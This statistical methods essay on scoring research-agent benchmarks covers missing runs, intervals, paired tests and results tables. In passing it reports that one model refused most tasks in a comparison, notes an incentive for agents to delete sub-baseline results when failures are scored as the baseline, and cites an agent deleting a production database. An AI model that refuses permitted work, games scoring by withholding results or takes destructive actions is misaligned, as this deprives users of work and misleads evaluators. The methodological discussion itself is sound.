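Garikaparthi and colleagues tested several agents once on each of ResearchGym's five tasks. The table gives normalised scores for three of them (Codex, Claude Code, and the GPT-5 agent with a hint about the withheld method) and for the baseline.

| ResearchGym task | Codex | GPT-5 agent with a hint | Claude Code | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.979 | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
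| Materials-science tokenization | 0.490 | 0.829 | – | 0.986 |
| Image–text retrieval | 0.966 | 0.928 | – | 0.977 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.171 | – | – | 0.959 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 0.021 | 0.217 | 0.828 |

The published averages count the missing results as zero. The same 15 cells allow several other comparisons:

| Treatment of missing results | Codex | GPT-5 agent with a hint | Claude Code |
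|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | **0.62** | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Leave out | 0.62 | **0.67** | 0.60 |
| Replace with the baseline's score | 0.62 | 0.72 | **0.82** |
| Use the baseline for missing results and for any worse than it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Compare only the two tasks that all three finished | **0.74** | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Worst case to best case | 0.62 | 0.53–0.73 | 0.24–0.84 |
| Average rank, with missing results last | **1.4** | 2.3 | 2.3 |
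| Wins in ten one-to-one comparisons, with ties as half | **8** | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same results, so the winner changes only because the rows treat missing results differently. The comparison is not a fair test of the agents. They used different models, Codex and Claude Code had larger budgets than the GPT-5 agent normally gets, and only the GPT-5 agent had a hint. With one run per task, luck may also explain some of the differences.

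### Filling the gap with a number

Counting failures as zero is simple and keeps an agent from raising its average by skipping hard tasks. It also suits unsupervised use, where a missing result may be worth nothing. But the meaning of zero depends on the scale.

| Scale | What a failed run equals if it counts as zero |
|---|---|
| ResearchGym's ratio to the reference | A result of zero on the task's own metric |
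| Auto-MD-bench | The placeholder predictions |
| AIRS-Bench | The worst valid run by any agent |
| Position between baseline and reference | The existing solution |

On the last of these scales, a failed run scores higher than any result below the baseline. All eleven results from the three ResearchGym agents are below the baseline, so an agent that submitted nothing on any task would have had the highest average.

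More generally, if a failed run gets the value $f$, the mean is

$$\text{completion rate} \times \text{valid-runs mean} + (1 - \text{completion rate}) \times f$$

Evaluators should therefore state $f$ and explain what it corresponds to on each task. Stating that "failures count as zero" is not enough unless readers know what level of performance a score of zero represents.

#### What earlier benchmarks did

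The same question came up in research on automated machine learning (AutoML), which develops software that selects and tunes standard models, because the programs sometimes crashed or ran out of time. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for such programs, rejects ignoring missing results because a program that failed on harder data could end up with a higher average. It also rejects replacing a missing result with the program's average on other parts of the same dataset, because this has the same drawback and the average cannot be calculated when the program fails on every part.

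The benchmark replaces a missing score with that of a constant predictor, which gives every case the same prediction. The benchmark paper acknowledges that this is a very harsh penalty. It also considers using the score of a random forest, a standard model that often works well without much tuning, because an AutoML program could realistically fall back on one if its own search failed. But a random forest also takes a long time to train on large datasets, so it might not be ready when the program needed it.

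Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same rule for research agents, because zero on their scale is the score of the placeholder predictions. An agent can copy the placeholder file in seconds, so a cautious agent that saves a valid file at the start can't score below zero. That makes the penalty easier to defend than an arbitrary zero.

#### Using the baseline instead

Replacing failures with the baseline's score makes sense when the user already has a working solution and keeps it if the agent delivers nothing. The user then loses only time and computing when the agent fails, and evaluators can report these losses separately.

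In the ResearchGym example, though, this treatment gives first place to Claude Code, which finished only two of the five tasks. Its three missing results get baseline scores of 0.96 to 0.99. On the time-series task, Claude Code gets 0.96 without producing a result, while Codex gets 0.17 for a poor one. Under this rule, an agent has an incentive to delete any result it expects to be worse than the baseline.

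A user who can fall back on the baseline after a failure can usually do so after a poor result too, if someone checks the result. Using the baseline's score in both cases means an agent no longer scores higher by failing than by finishing with a poor result. The three agents then tie at 0.95, because none of them beat the baseline on any task in these runs. The tie is accurate for a user who needs an improvement on existing work.

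The tie also hides differences in how unreliable and how poor the results were. A user who can't check results, or has no baseline to fall back on, needs a comparison method that counts them.

### Comparing only shared tasks

Another option is to compare agents only on tasks that all of them finished. This prevents an agent from looking better just because it missed the hard tasks. Codex and the hinted GPT-5 agent finished four of the same ResearchGym tasks, and Codex averages 0.73 on those to the hinted agent's 0.67. The hinted agent leads when each agent is averaged over every task it finished, but only because Codex's average then includes its 0.17 on the time-series task, which the hinted agent did not finish.

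But the comparison depends on which other agents are included. Adding Claude Code leaves only two shared tasks and increases Codex's lead over the hinted agent from 0.07 to 0.29, even though neither agent's results have changed. In a large group, one agent that often fails could remove most of the benchmark's tasks from the comparison, and probably the hardest ones.

When agents run each task several times, evaluators also have to decide how many valid runs a task needs to count as finished. In Auto-MD-bench, every agent had at least one valid run on every task, so requiring one valid run would keep all 15 tasks, while requiring three would keep six. Matching individual runs, as Ko and colleagues did with their 44 pairs, uses more of the data.

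Shared tasks are most useful as a check on another comparison. If an agent leads when all tasks are included and failures count as zero, but not on the shared tasks, its advantage probably comes from finishing more often. For Fusion and UCB, completion rates explained nearly the whole difference.

### Best-case and worst-case bounds

Evaluators can put bounds on missing scores in the same way as on void runs, by calculating the average once with the lowest plausible score for every missing run and once with the highest. The distance between the two averages is

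$$(1 - \text{completion rate}) \times (\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value})$$

When few results are missing, the range of possible averages can be narrow enough to show that they couldn't reverse a finding. Ko and colleagues tested whether predicted program output helped Fusion write better programs from the same starting point. They had results for 150 of 153 starting points, and the predictions raised the average by 6.55 percentile points. Even if each of the three missing differences were anywhere from −100 to +100, the average gain would be between 4.52 and 8.44 points. The missing results couldn't have reversed the gain, although random variation still could have.

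When many results are missing, the range may be too wide to use. AI Scientist v2 lacks 12 of 45 scores. If those runs could have scored anywhere from 0 to 1, its mean could be anywhere from 0.355 to 0.622, a range that includes the means of all three other agents.

For a more realistic upper limit, we can assume that each of the 12 missing runs would have matched the best agent's average on the same task. AI Scientist v2's mean would then be 0.489, still below Codex (0.517) and Autoresearch (0.518), so the missing runs are unlikely to explain why it ranks behind them. That mean is above AIDE's 0.474, so the order of those two agents depends on how the evaluators treat failures.

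Setting the limits takes judgement, and evaluators should do it before they see the results. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, and the best agent's average is not a strict maximum because single runs can score higher. The bounds also show only how well the agent might have done if it had finished. For a user who needs a result every time, an unfinished run is a known failure rather than missing information.

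### Ranks and one-to-one wins

Ranking the agents on each task, with failures last, avoids having to score a failed run. In the ResearchGym example, Codex has the best average rank, 1.4, and the other two agents tie at 2.3. The hinted agent finished four tasks and Claude Code finished only two, but they tie because Claude Code did better on the two tasks they both finished.

The penalty for last place also grows with the number of agents. An agent that fails on a task gets rank 3 among three agents and rank 14 among fourteen. It would get the same rank for a valid result that is slightly worse than everyone else's.

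In one-to-one comparisons, the agent with the better score wins the task. An agent with no valid result loses to one that has a valid result, and two agents without valid results tie. Codex wins 4–1 against each of the other two agents. The hinted agent and Claude Code each win two tasks against the other and tie on time-series explanation, where neither had a valid result.

AutoML researchers also used this kind of count. *AutoMLBench* (2022) gives the number of datasets on which each program ran successfully, its average performance, and a grid of how often each program beat each of the others. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020) has separate columns for wins, losses and failures, and counts a dataset as a failure if the program failed on any of its ten splits.

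The separate column for failures showed a difference that average rank hid. On 39 datasets, the program H2O AutoML had 8 wins, 29 losses and 2 failures in an earlier benchmark, but 7 wins, 23 losses and 9 failures when the AutoGluon researchers ran it themselves. They think the earlier benchmark had fewer failures because it retried programs that failed, which they did not do. H2O's average rank was nearly the same in both cases, 3.44 and 3.50.

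#### How Elo ratings work

Elo ratings turn many head-to-head results into a single number per player. Lupidi and colleagues treat each AIRS-Bench agent as a player, the published best results as another player, and each comparison on a task as a game. A game is a tie if neither agent has a valid submission or if both have the same score.

They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent $a$ a skill $\theta_a$ and assumes that its chance of beating agent $b$ is

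$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_b - \theta_a}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the skills that best match the recorded wins and ties. The order of the games doesn't affect the skills, unlike with traditional chess ratings, which change after every game. A last step rescales the skills so that the average is 1000 and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The rescaled ratings can be converted back into win probabilities. Greedy gpt-oss-120b is rated 1122 and CWM in MLGym is rated 1076, a 46-point gap that means gpt-oss-120b should win about 57% of their comparisons. Its all-runs mean is a third higher than CWM's, but it also fails more often, and every failure against a valid CWM run counts as a loss.

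Elo can also separate agents with the same mean. Devstral with greedy search and GPT-4o in MLGym both average 0.18, but GPT-4o's rating is 70 points higher, which corresponds to beating Devstral 60% of the time. Devstral's better results in its valid runs probably help its rating less than its mean, because Elo counts large and small wins equally. This may also be why o3-mini, the most reliable of the top three agents, has the highest rating but not the highest mean.

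The method suits benchmarks whose scores are hard to convert to a common scale. But when two agents both fail a task, each gets half a win, which narrows the gaps between agents on tasks that almost none of them finish. Users also can't tell from a rating how often an agent will deliver a result or how good the result will be. A lead of 100 points could come from greater reliability or from small but consistent advantages in quality.

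### Curves that keep every run

A curve can show failures without giving them a score. For each threshold $x$, it shows the share of all runs that scored at least $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{runs with a score of at least } x}{\text{all runs}}$$

Failed runs stay in the denominator but never reach any threshold. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two points on such a curve for agents that repair and maintain computer systems, the share of attempts with at least half the available credit and the share with full credit. The best agent had a mean score of 89.2% but got full credit in only 77.8% of attempts.

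The usual three numbers can all be read from the full curve. Suppose two agents make ten runs each on a task where the baseline scores 0.65:

- Agent A fails three times and scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9.
- Agent B never fails and scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Threshold | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid score | 70% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 | 70% | 80% |
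| At least 0.65 (the baseline) | 60% | 30% |
| At least 0.8 | 30% | 10% |

The first row is the completion rate and the third is the win rate. If scores run from 0 to 1, the area under the whole curve is the all-runs mean with failures as zero:

$$\text{all-runs mean} = \int_0^1 S(x)\,dx$$

This holds because a run that scores 0.7 counts towards the curve at every threshold up to 0.7, so it adds 0.7 to the total, which is then divided by the number of runs. The areas are 0.52 for A and 0.56 for B. B has the higher completion rate and mean, while A wins twice as often. The curves cross between 0.5 and 0.6, so B is better for someone who needs at least a modest result, and A is better for someone who needs to beat the baseline.

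Ko and colleagues' eight-hour runs contain a real example. The thresholds are Kaggle's medal cutoffs, which differ by task, rather than raw scores.

| | Valid submission | Any medal | Gold medal | All-runs mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE on its own | 78.4% | 21.6% | 11.8% | 36.9 |
| Fusion | 96.1% | 21.6% | 5.9% | 47.2 |

Both agents won 11 medals in 51 runs. AIDE on its own won six golds to Fusion's three, but Fusion had more valid submissions and a much higher mean percentile, so ranking the agents by golds would reverse their order. Ko and colleagues prefer the percentile because no version of AIDE won gold on 12 of the 17 tasks, and more than half of all golds came from a single task with only 50 teams.

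Researchers who compare optimisation software use a related graph called a performance profile. For each problem, they divide a program's running time by that of the fastest program. The graph shows the share of problems that each program solved within 1, 2 or 10 times the fastest time. If a program fails on 20% of the problems, its curve levels off at 80%.

A profile of this kind changes when a faster program joins the comparison, because all the ratios depend on the fastest one. Curves of normalised scores avoid this if the evaluators keep the anchors fixed. When evaluators combine several tasks, they should also give each task the same number of runs or weight the runs to compensate. Otherwise, the tasks with the most runs will dominate the curve.

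If one agent's curve is never below another's, its completion rate and win rate are at least as high, and so is its all-runs mean if failures are given a value no higher than the worst valid score. The other agent can still have a higher valid-runs mean, because the better agent may have mediocre scores on tasks where the other agent has none. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on what score a user needs and how bad a failure is.

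## How many tasks and repeated runs a comparison needs

Evaluating the same agents again would change their scores and might change their ranking. An agent can score higher or lower by chance when it repeats a task, and a different set of tasks might favor a different agent.

Tu and colleagues estimated both effects for the 13 agents in Science Prediction Universe, using their scores on the 100 public tasks. They simulated 10,000 reruns by adding to every score random variation of the size they had measured when one agent repeated its tasks. The six highest-scoring agents stayed ahead of the other seven in 98.6% of the simulations. When each simulation also drew a new sample of tasks, those six stayed ahead in only 69.2%.

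The first figure supports a claim about these agents only on these 100 tasks. Someone choosing an agent for new work needs the second figure, which supports a claim about the same agents on tasks of this kind in general.

### The standard error of an average

Suppose an agent makes $R$ runs on each of $T$ tasks. Its true average score varies from task to task with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, and its runs on any one task vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. The standard error of its overall average is

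$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{T \times R}}$$

If a claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark, the first term drops out because those tasks are fixed. The table uses a task spread of 0.30 and a run spread of 0.20.

| Tasks × runs | Total runs | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 0.052 | 0.144 |
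| 20 × 3 | 60 | 0.026 | 0.072 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| 60 × 1 | 60 | 0.026 | 0.047 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Going from three runs to ten on each of 20 tasks takes 140 extra runs and barely changes the last column. Even unlimited runs on those tasks would only lower it to 0.067, whereas one run on each of 60 tasks lowers it to 0.047.

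Evaluators can estimate the standard error without knowing the two spreads separately. They can average the runs on each task, take the standard deviation of the task averages and divide it by $\sqrt{T}$. The result covers both sources of variation because the task averages already include the variation between runs. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent's five task averages have a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives a standard error of 0.107. With so few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval around the agent's average of 0.39 runs from about 0.10 to 0.69.

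Benchmarks differ in how much of the variation in scores comes from tasks and how much from repeated runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues report standard deviations between runs of 0.14 to 0.50, depending on the task (about 0.37 pooled). Even if all five tasks were equally hard, their three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so most of the observed 0.24 between tasks could be chance variation between runs. More runs per task would have reduced that chance variation.

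Repeated runs would help less in Science Prediction Universe. Tu and colleagues ran 29 of the public tasks five times each with GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort, and found a spread of 0.150 between runs of the same task and 0.219 between task averages. From this, the standard error for 100 tasks would be about 0.026 with one run per task and 0.022 with five. At the average price of $66 per run, one run per task would cost about $6,600 and five would cost about $33,000.

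### What repeated runs still buy

A single run per task can't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose one agent solves ten of 20 tasks every time and fails the others every time, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%. With three runs per task, the first agent has mixed results on none of the tasks and the second on about 15.

*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found many such mixed results. Its benchmark has 85 hard tasks in which an agent has an hour to repair or rebuild part of a scientific simulation program. The agent succeeds only if the numerical results match a hidden reference. Among the 14 models with at least three valid attempts on every task, 28% of the model–task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. Gemini's outcome changed on 33 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's on only eight.

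Repeated runs can also change the explanation for a gap between agents. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 engineering and machine-learning tasks. The best and worst models were 0.237 apart on the average of three runs, but only 0.122 apart on the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less consistently. Separately, running Kimi K2.7 Code in its own harness instead of Claude Code raised its average score by 0.055. No model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses.

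Three runs are still few for judging reliability on any one task. Under the interval described next, an agent that succeeds in three out of three runs could have a true success rate as low as 44%, and one that succeeds in ten out of ten could have a rate as low as 72%.

### An interval for a win rate

The GPT-5 agent won 1 of its 15 ResearchGym runs. The simplest interval for a rate, the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −6% to 19%, which is impossible at one end and too low at the other. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

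$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 1 win in 15, this gives about 1% to 30%.

Even that is too narrow for a claim about other tasks, because it treats the 15 runs as independent. They come from five tasks, and three runs on one task share its data, its baseline and its difficulty. If the baseline is nearly unbeatable, all three runs will probably lose, and the second and third add little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, which reduces the effective number of runs to

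$$\frac{n}{1 + (R - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ResearchGym's 15 runs provide as much information as 7.5 independent runs, and the interval widens to about 1% to 42%. A single win is too little data to estimate the real correlation.

The same problem matters more in AIRS-Bench, which has far more runs. About 44 wins in 2,800 runs give a Wilson interval of 1.2% to 2.1%, but that interval treats all runs as independent, and every win came from four of the 20 tasks. Even if those four had equal win rates, the standard error calculated from the 20 task averages would be about three times the one that assumes independence.

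Tasks can also resemble each other. Of ScienceIDE's 85 hard tasks, 64 come from two simulation programs, and Geng and colleagues warn that the number of tasks overstates how much independent science the benchmark covers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both have a success rate of about 47.3% on one of those two programs, but on a third program with only nine tasks, Astra's rate is 96.3% and Sol's is 38.5%. A benchmark with a different mix of programs could therefore report a much larger or smaller gap between the two models.

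### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators should compare them task by task. In this example, each score is an average over the agent's runs:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.600 |
| Agent B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.548 |
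| Difference | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.053 |

The eight per-task differences between the agents have a mean of 0.053 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so the mean has a standard error of 0.012 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08. If the evaluators instead treat the two rows as separate samples, the standard error is 0.12, which is too large to distinguish the difference from zero. It is larger mostly because it includes variation in task difficulty, which affects both agents.

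Particular agents tend to do well on particular tasks, and pairing doesn't remove this effect. Tu and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in single-run scores to it and 20% to variation between runs. On those figures, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of a comparison between two agents by only about 16%, the same reduction as adding 41% more tasks.

#### Resampling by task

Bootstrapping gives an interval without assuming the differences are normally distributed. The evaluators draw eight tasks at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and average their differences. One draw might be tasks 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with an average difference of 0.046. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval, which here is roughly 0.03 to 0.07. With only eight tasks, this interval is a little too narrow, as the wider interval above shows.

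Each resampling draw has to take a whole task, with all its runs by both agents. If the evaluators resample individual runs within fixed tasks, as Geng and colleagues do, the interval covers only the variation between runs on those tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top result in ScienceIDE, solving 57 of 85 tasks. As an estimate of its success rate on tasks of this kind, that result has a Wilson interval of 57% to 76%, even if all 85 tasks are independent.

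#### An exact test for wins

The coin-toss check for individual test items also works for whole tasks. Suppose that on 30 tasks, with one run each, both agents beat the baseline on ten, neither does on 11, A alone does on seven and B alone on two. A's win rate is 57% and B's is 40%. The agents differ on nine tasks. If they were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7–2, in either direction, would be

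$$2 \times \frac{1 + 9 + 36}{2^9} \approx 0.18$$

A gap of 17 percentage points is therefore quite compatible with chance.

By the same calculation, a comparison needs at least six tasks to reach the usual 5% threshold. If two agents are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all five of five tasks is 2/32, or 6.25%, and the chance that one wins six of six is 3.1%. ResearchGym has five tasks, so no result on it can reach the 5% level in this kind of test. Codex led each of the other two agents 4–1 in the previous section, but equally good agents would produce a lead at least that large 37.5% of the time.

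When scores are available, a sign-flip test uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. In the eight-task example, the evaluators reverse the signs of the differences in all 256 possible ways and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. Four combinations qualify, so the probability is 1.6%. A test that counts only which agent was ahead on each task, 7–1 in this example, gives 7%.

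### Correcting for many comparisons

Thirteen agents make 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good and the evaluators tested every pair at the 5% level, they would expect about four false differences.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of finding even one false difference across a set of comparisons at 5% or less. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and check them in order, stopping at the first that fails. With four comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, the first two pass because they are below 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third fails because it is above 0.025, although it would have passed the 0.05 threshold for a single comparison.

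Tu and colleagues applied this correction to all 78 pairs of agents, using a paired test based on the ranks of the differences. Seventeen pairs differed significantly after the correction, by 0.14 to 0.29, each pairing an agent in the top six with one in the bottom seven.

That doesn't mean the agents within a group are equally good. For a single test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that evaluators have an 80% chance of detecting is about

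$$2.8 \times \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With $s_d = 0.40$ and 100 tasks, this is 0.11. The strictest level in a Holm correction for 78 pairs raises the multiplier to 4.26 and the detectable difference to 0.17. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in a single test would take about 500 tasks.

Missing results make it harder to detect a difference between agents. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 higher than Qwen3.8 Max, but the test did not detect a difference because Fable had refused most tasks, leaving at most 30 for the comparison.

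Evaluators can avoid much of this penalty by choosing a few comparisons in advance. If they want to know only whether a new agent beats each of three existing ones, they need to correct for three tests, not for every pair on the leaderboard.

### What published evaluations do

| Benchmark or study | Agents | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym (main test) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Spread over three runs |
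| AIRS-Bench | 14 | 20 | At least 10 | At least 2,800 | 95% interval for each agent |
| Beyond Final Scores | 7 | 36 | 3 | 756 | Average and best of three |
| Science Prediction Universe (public tasks) | 13 | 100 | 1, plus 5 more on 29 tasks for one agent | 1,445 | Intervals by task, corrected paired tests |
| ScienceIDE (hard tasks) | 15 | 85 | At least 3, but 1 for Fable | 3,982 | 95% intervals for repeats only |

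AIRS-Bench is strongest on repeated runs, but it has only 20 tasks. Its top three agents average 0.402, 0.400 and 0.391, and gaps that small are very weak evidence of which would lead on other tasks. Lupidi and colleagues first created about 100 tasks and kept 20 to make the benchmark tractable and accurate. Two runs on each of 100 tasks would have taken as many runs as ten on each of 20 and, with the spreads used earlier, would have given a standard error of 0.033 instead of 0.069. The smaller standard error would have helped little if many of the other 80 tasks were faulty, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic error.

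Science Prediction Universe has the best design of the five for comparing agents. It runs each agent once on many tasks, which keeps the comparison precise, and repeats a sample of the tasks to measure how much results vary between runs. Four of the 29 repeated tasks accounted for 71% of that variation. The main weakness is that only one agent did the repeat runs, and the others may be more or less consistent.

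In ScienceIDE, Fable 5.1 scores highest at 67.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. Geng and colleagues warn against treating this ranking as established, because Fable has only one attempt per task and the intervals for Opus and Astra overlap. It is much safer to report the larger gap between these three models and the eleven that score under 40%.

### When only a few runs are affordable

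Lupidi and colleagues say computing cost makes it hard to get statistically significant results. If every AIRS-Bench run used its full 24 hours, 2,800 runs would take 67,200 GPU-hours, or more than seven years on a single GPU. Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model use for their whole study. Their average cost per run ranged from $3.90 for LongCat 2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. Repeated runs are sometimes cheap, though. At ScienceIDE's estimated $7.90 per task, two more attempts by Fable at all 85 tasks would have cost about $1,300.

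New tasks cost money too. If building a task costs $c_{\text{task}}$ and running every agent on it once costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

With spreads of 0.20 and 0.30, and a task that costs 20 times as much to build as to run, the best number of runs per task is three. If the tasks already exist, or if there are so many agents that running them all on a task costs more than building it, one run per task is enough to compare averages.

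An evaluator who has only 15 runs per agent should therefore usually choose 15 tasks with one run each rather than five tasks with three runs each. With the same spreads, this lowers the standard error from 0.144 to 0.093. The evaluator loses nearly all information about reliability but can recover some of it by repeating two or three tasks.

Fifteen runs can still support some useful claims. One win can show that an agent is able to beat a baseline, provided the win exceeds the noise margin and persists when the evaluators retrain the winning program. ResearchGym's results also make it unlikely that the GPT-5 agent would win most of its runs on those five tasks. But 15 runs are too few to distinguish a win rate of 5% from one of 20%, or to rank the GPT-5 agent against an agent that wins two or three runs out of 15.

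Evaluators also need to fix the number of runs before they start. If they test after each batch and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, five such checks raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. If they later get money for more runs, they can add them for every agent and report both the planned result and the extended one.

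## Writing a results table in which no number hides another

Suppose evaluators test three agents on 20 tasks with three runs per task, so each agent has 60 runs. The baseline scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. Agent A is cautious and nearly always delivers a result. Agent B tries more ambitious methods and fails more often. Agent C does no research and submits the baseline's output every time.

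| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 57 (95%) | 42 (70%) | **60 (100%)** |
| Wins | 18 (30%) | **27 (45%)** | 0 |
| Valid-runs mean | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0 |
| All-runs mean, with failures worth 0 | 0.095 | **0.245** | 0 |
| All-runs mean, with failures worth −1 | **0.045** | −0.055 | 0 |

Every agent leads in at least one row. An evaluator who published only the completion rate would rank C first, even though C never beat the baseline. B leads on wins and on the valid-runs mean. B also leads on the all-runs mean if failed runs score 0, but A leads if each failed run is penalized by the whole gap between baseline and reference.

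### The break-even cost of a failure

Let $c$ be what a failed run costs the user, measured on the same scale as the scores. A's valid scores add up to 57 × 0.10 = 5.7, and it failed three times. B's add up to 42 × 0.35 = 14.7, and it failed 18 times. Their all-runs means are therefore

$$\text{A: } \frac{5.7 - 3c}{60} = 0.095 - 0.05c \qquad \text{B: } \frac{14.7 - 18c}{60} = 0.245 - 0.30c$$

The two are equal when 0.15 = 0.25$c$, so the break-even cost is 0.6. B's valid runs earn 9 points more than A's in total, but B fails 15 more times, and 9 / 15 = 0.6 is the most that each extra failure can cost before B loses its lead. For any two agents that have the same number of runs,

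$$c^* = \frac{\text{difference in total valid score}}{\text{difference in number of failures}}$$

C's mean is always 0, so A falls behind C once a failure costs more than 0.095 / 0.05 = 1.9.

| Cost of a failed run | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Agent B |
| Between 0.6 and 1.9 | Agent A |
| Above 1.9 | Agent C, which means keeping the baseline |

A penalty of 0.6 means that a failed run hurts the user as much as losing 60% of the improvement from baseline to reference. If a team runs an agent overnight and keeps its old model when the run fails, it loses little more than computing time, so it should choose B. A company that needs a new model every Monday and has to call in an engineer when the agent fails might set the penalty near 1 and choose A.

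Users also need to count the cost of the alternative. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, compares keeping an AI system with handing its tasks back to a person. Suppose the system fails at rate $p_1$, the person fails at a lower rate $p_f$ but costs an extra $f$ per task, and each failure is counted as a loss of 1. Keeping the system is then cheaper when $f > p_1 - p_f$. For example, if the system fails 30% of the time, the person fails 10% of the time and $f$ is 0.25, the loss per task is 0.30 with the system and 0.35 with the person. A metric that counts only failures would favour the person however large $f$ is, much as the completion rate favours C.

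A single value of $c$ also assumes that all failures are equally bad. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) disputes this. An agent that returns a result in the wrong format does little damage, while one that deletes a production database may do a great deal. The comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of failure severity as well as averages. It also points out that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person works alongside the agent, but not when the agent works alone.

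### Counts in nested outcomes

The first part of the full table covers the runs from start to finish. Each main row counts a subset of the runs in the main row before it, and the void and disqualified runs have their own rows.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 61 | 63 | 60 |
| *Void, replaced by new runs* | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs counted | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Left a submission | 59 | 49 | 60 |
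| *Disqualified* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid | 57 | 42 | 60 |
| Above the baseline by the margin | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| Above the reference | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Readers can work out the other failures by subtraction. B produced 49 submissions, of which 42 were valid and two were disqualified, so the other five were invalid. Another 11 runs produced no submission.

A results table needs a row for submissions to distinguish runs that submitted nothing from runs that made an invalid submission. In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues report the shares of runs that made any submission and a valid one. With the AIDE harness, o1-preview submitted something in 98.4% of runs and GPT-4o in 70.7%, and the valid shares were 82.8% and 54.9%. Both agents therefore made invalid submissions in about 16% of runs. Nearly all of the difference in completion came from runs without a submission, which were 1.6% for o1-preview and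 29.3% for GPT-4o. A better format checker might help both agents equally and leave the gap unchanged.

Each of their medal columns excludes higher medals, which makes the columns easier to misread. For o1-preview they show 3.4% bronze, 4.1% silver and 9.4% gold, and a reader could take 3.4% as the share that reached at least bronze. Nested columns would show 16.9% at bronze or better, 13.5% at silver or better and 9.4% at gold.

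The void row needs a rule that evaluators set in advance. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which compares harnesses for agents that operate computer screens, reruns attempts when the environment or the grader fails, under the same retry policy for both harnesses. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) records every attempt, scored or not. In one group of 36 tasks, all 23 attempts without a score ended when the agent's own script crashed. The paper also describes a software environment that lacked a library the task's evaluation function needed. A count of unscored attempts alone would not distinguish an agent's bug from a faulty set-up.

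### Scores, spread and intervals

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate (95% interval) | 95% (81–99%) | 70% (52–83%) | 100% |
| Win rate (95% interval) | 30% (17–48%) | 45% (29–62%) | 0% |
| Valid-runs mean | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| All-runs mean, failures worth 0 (95% interval) | 0.095 (0.04 to 0.15) | 0.245 (0.10 to 0.39) | 0 |
| All-runs mean, failures worth −1 | 0.045 | −0.055 | 0 |
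| Middle half of valid scores | −0.06 to 0.16 | −0.02 to 0.60 | 0 |
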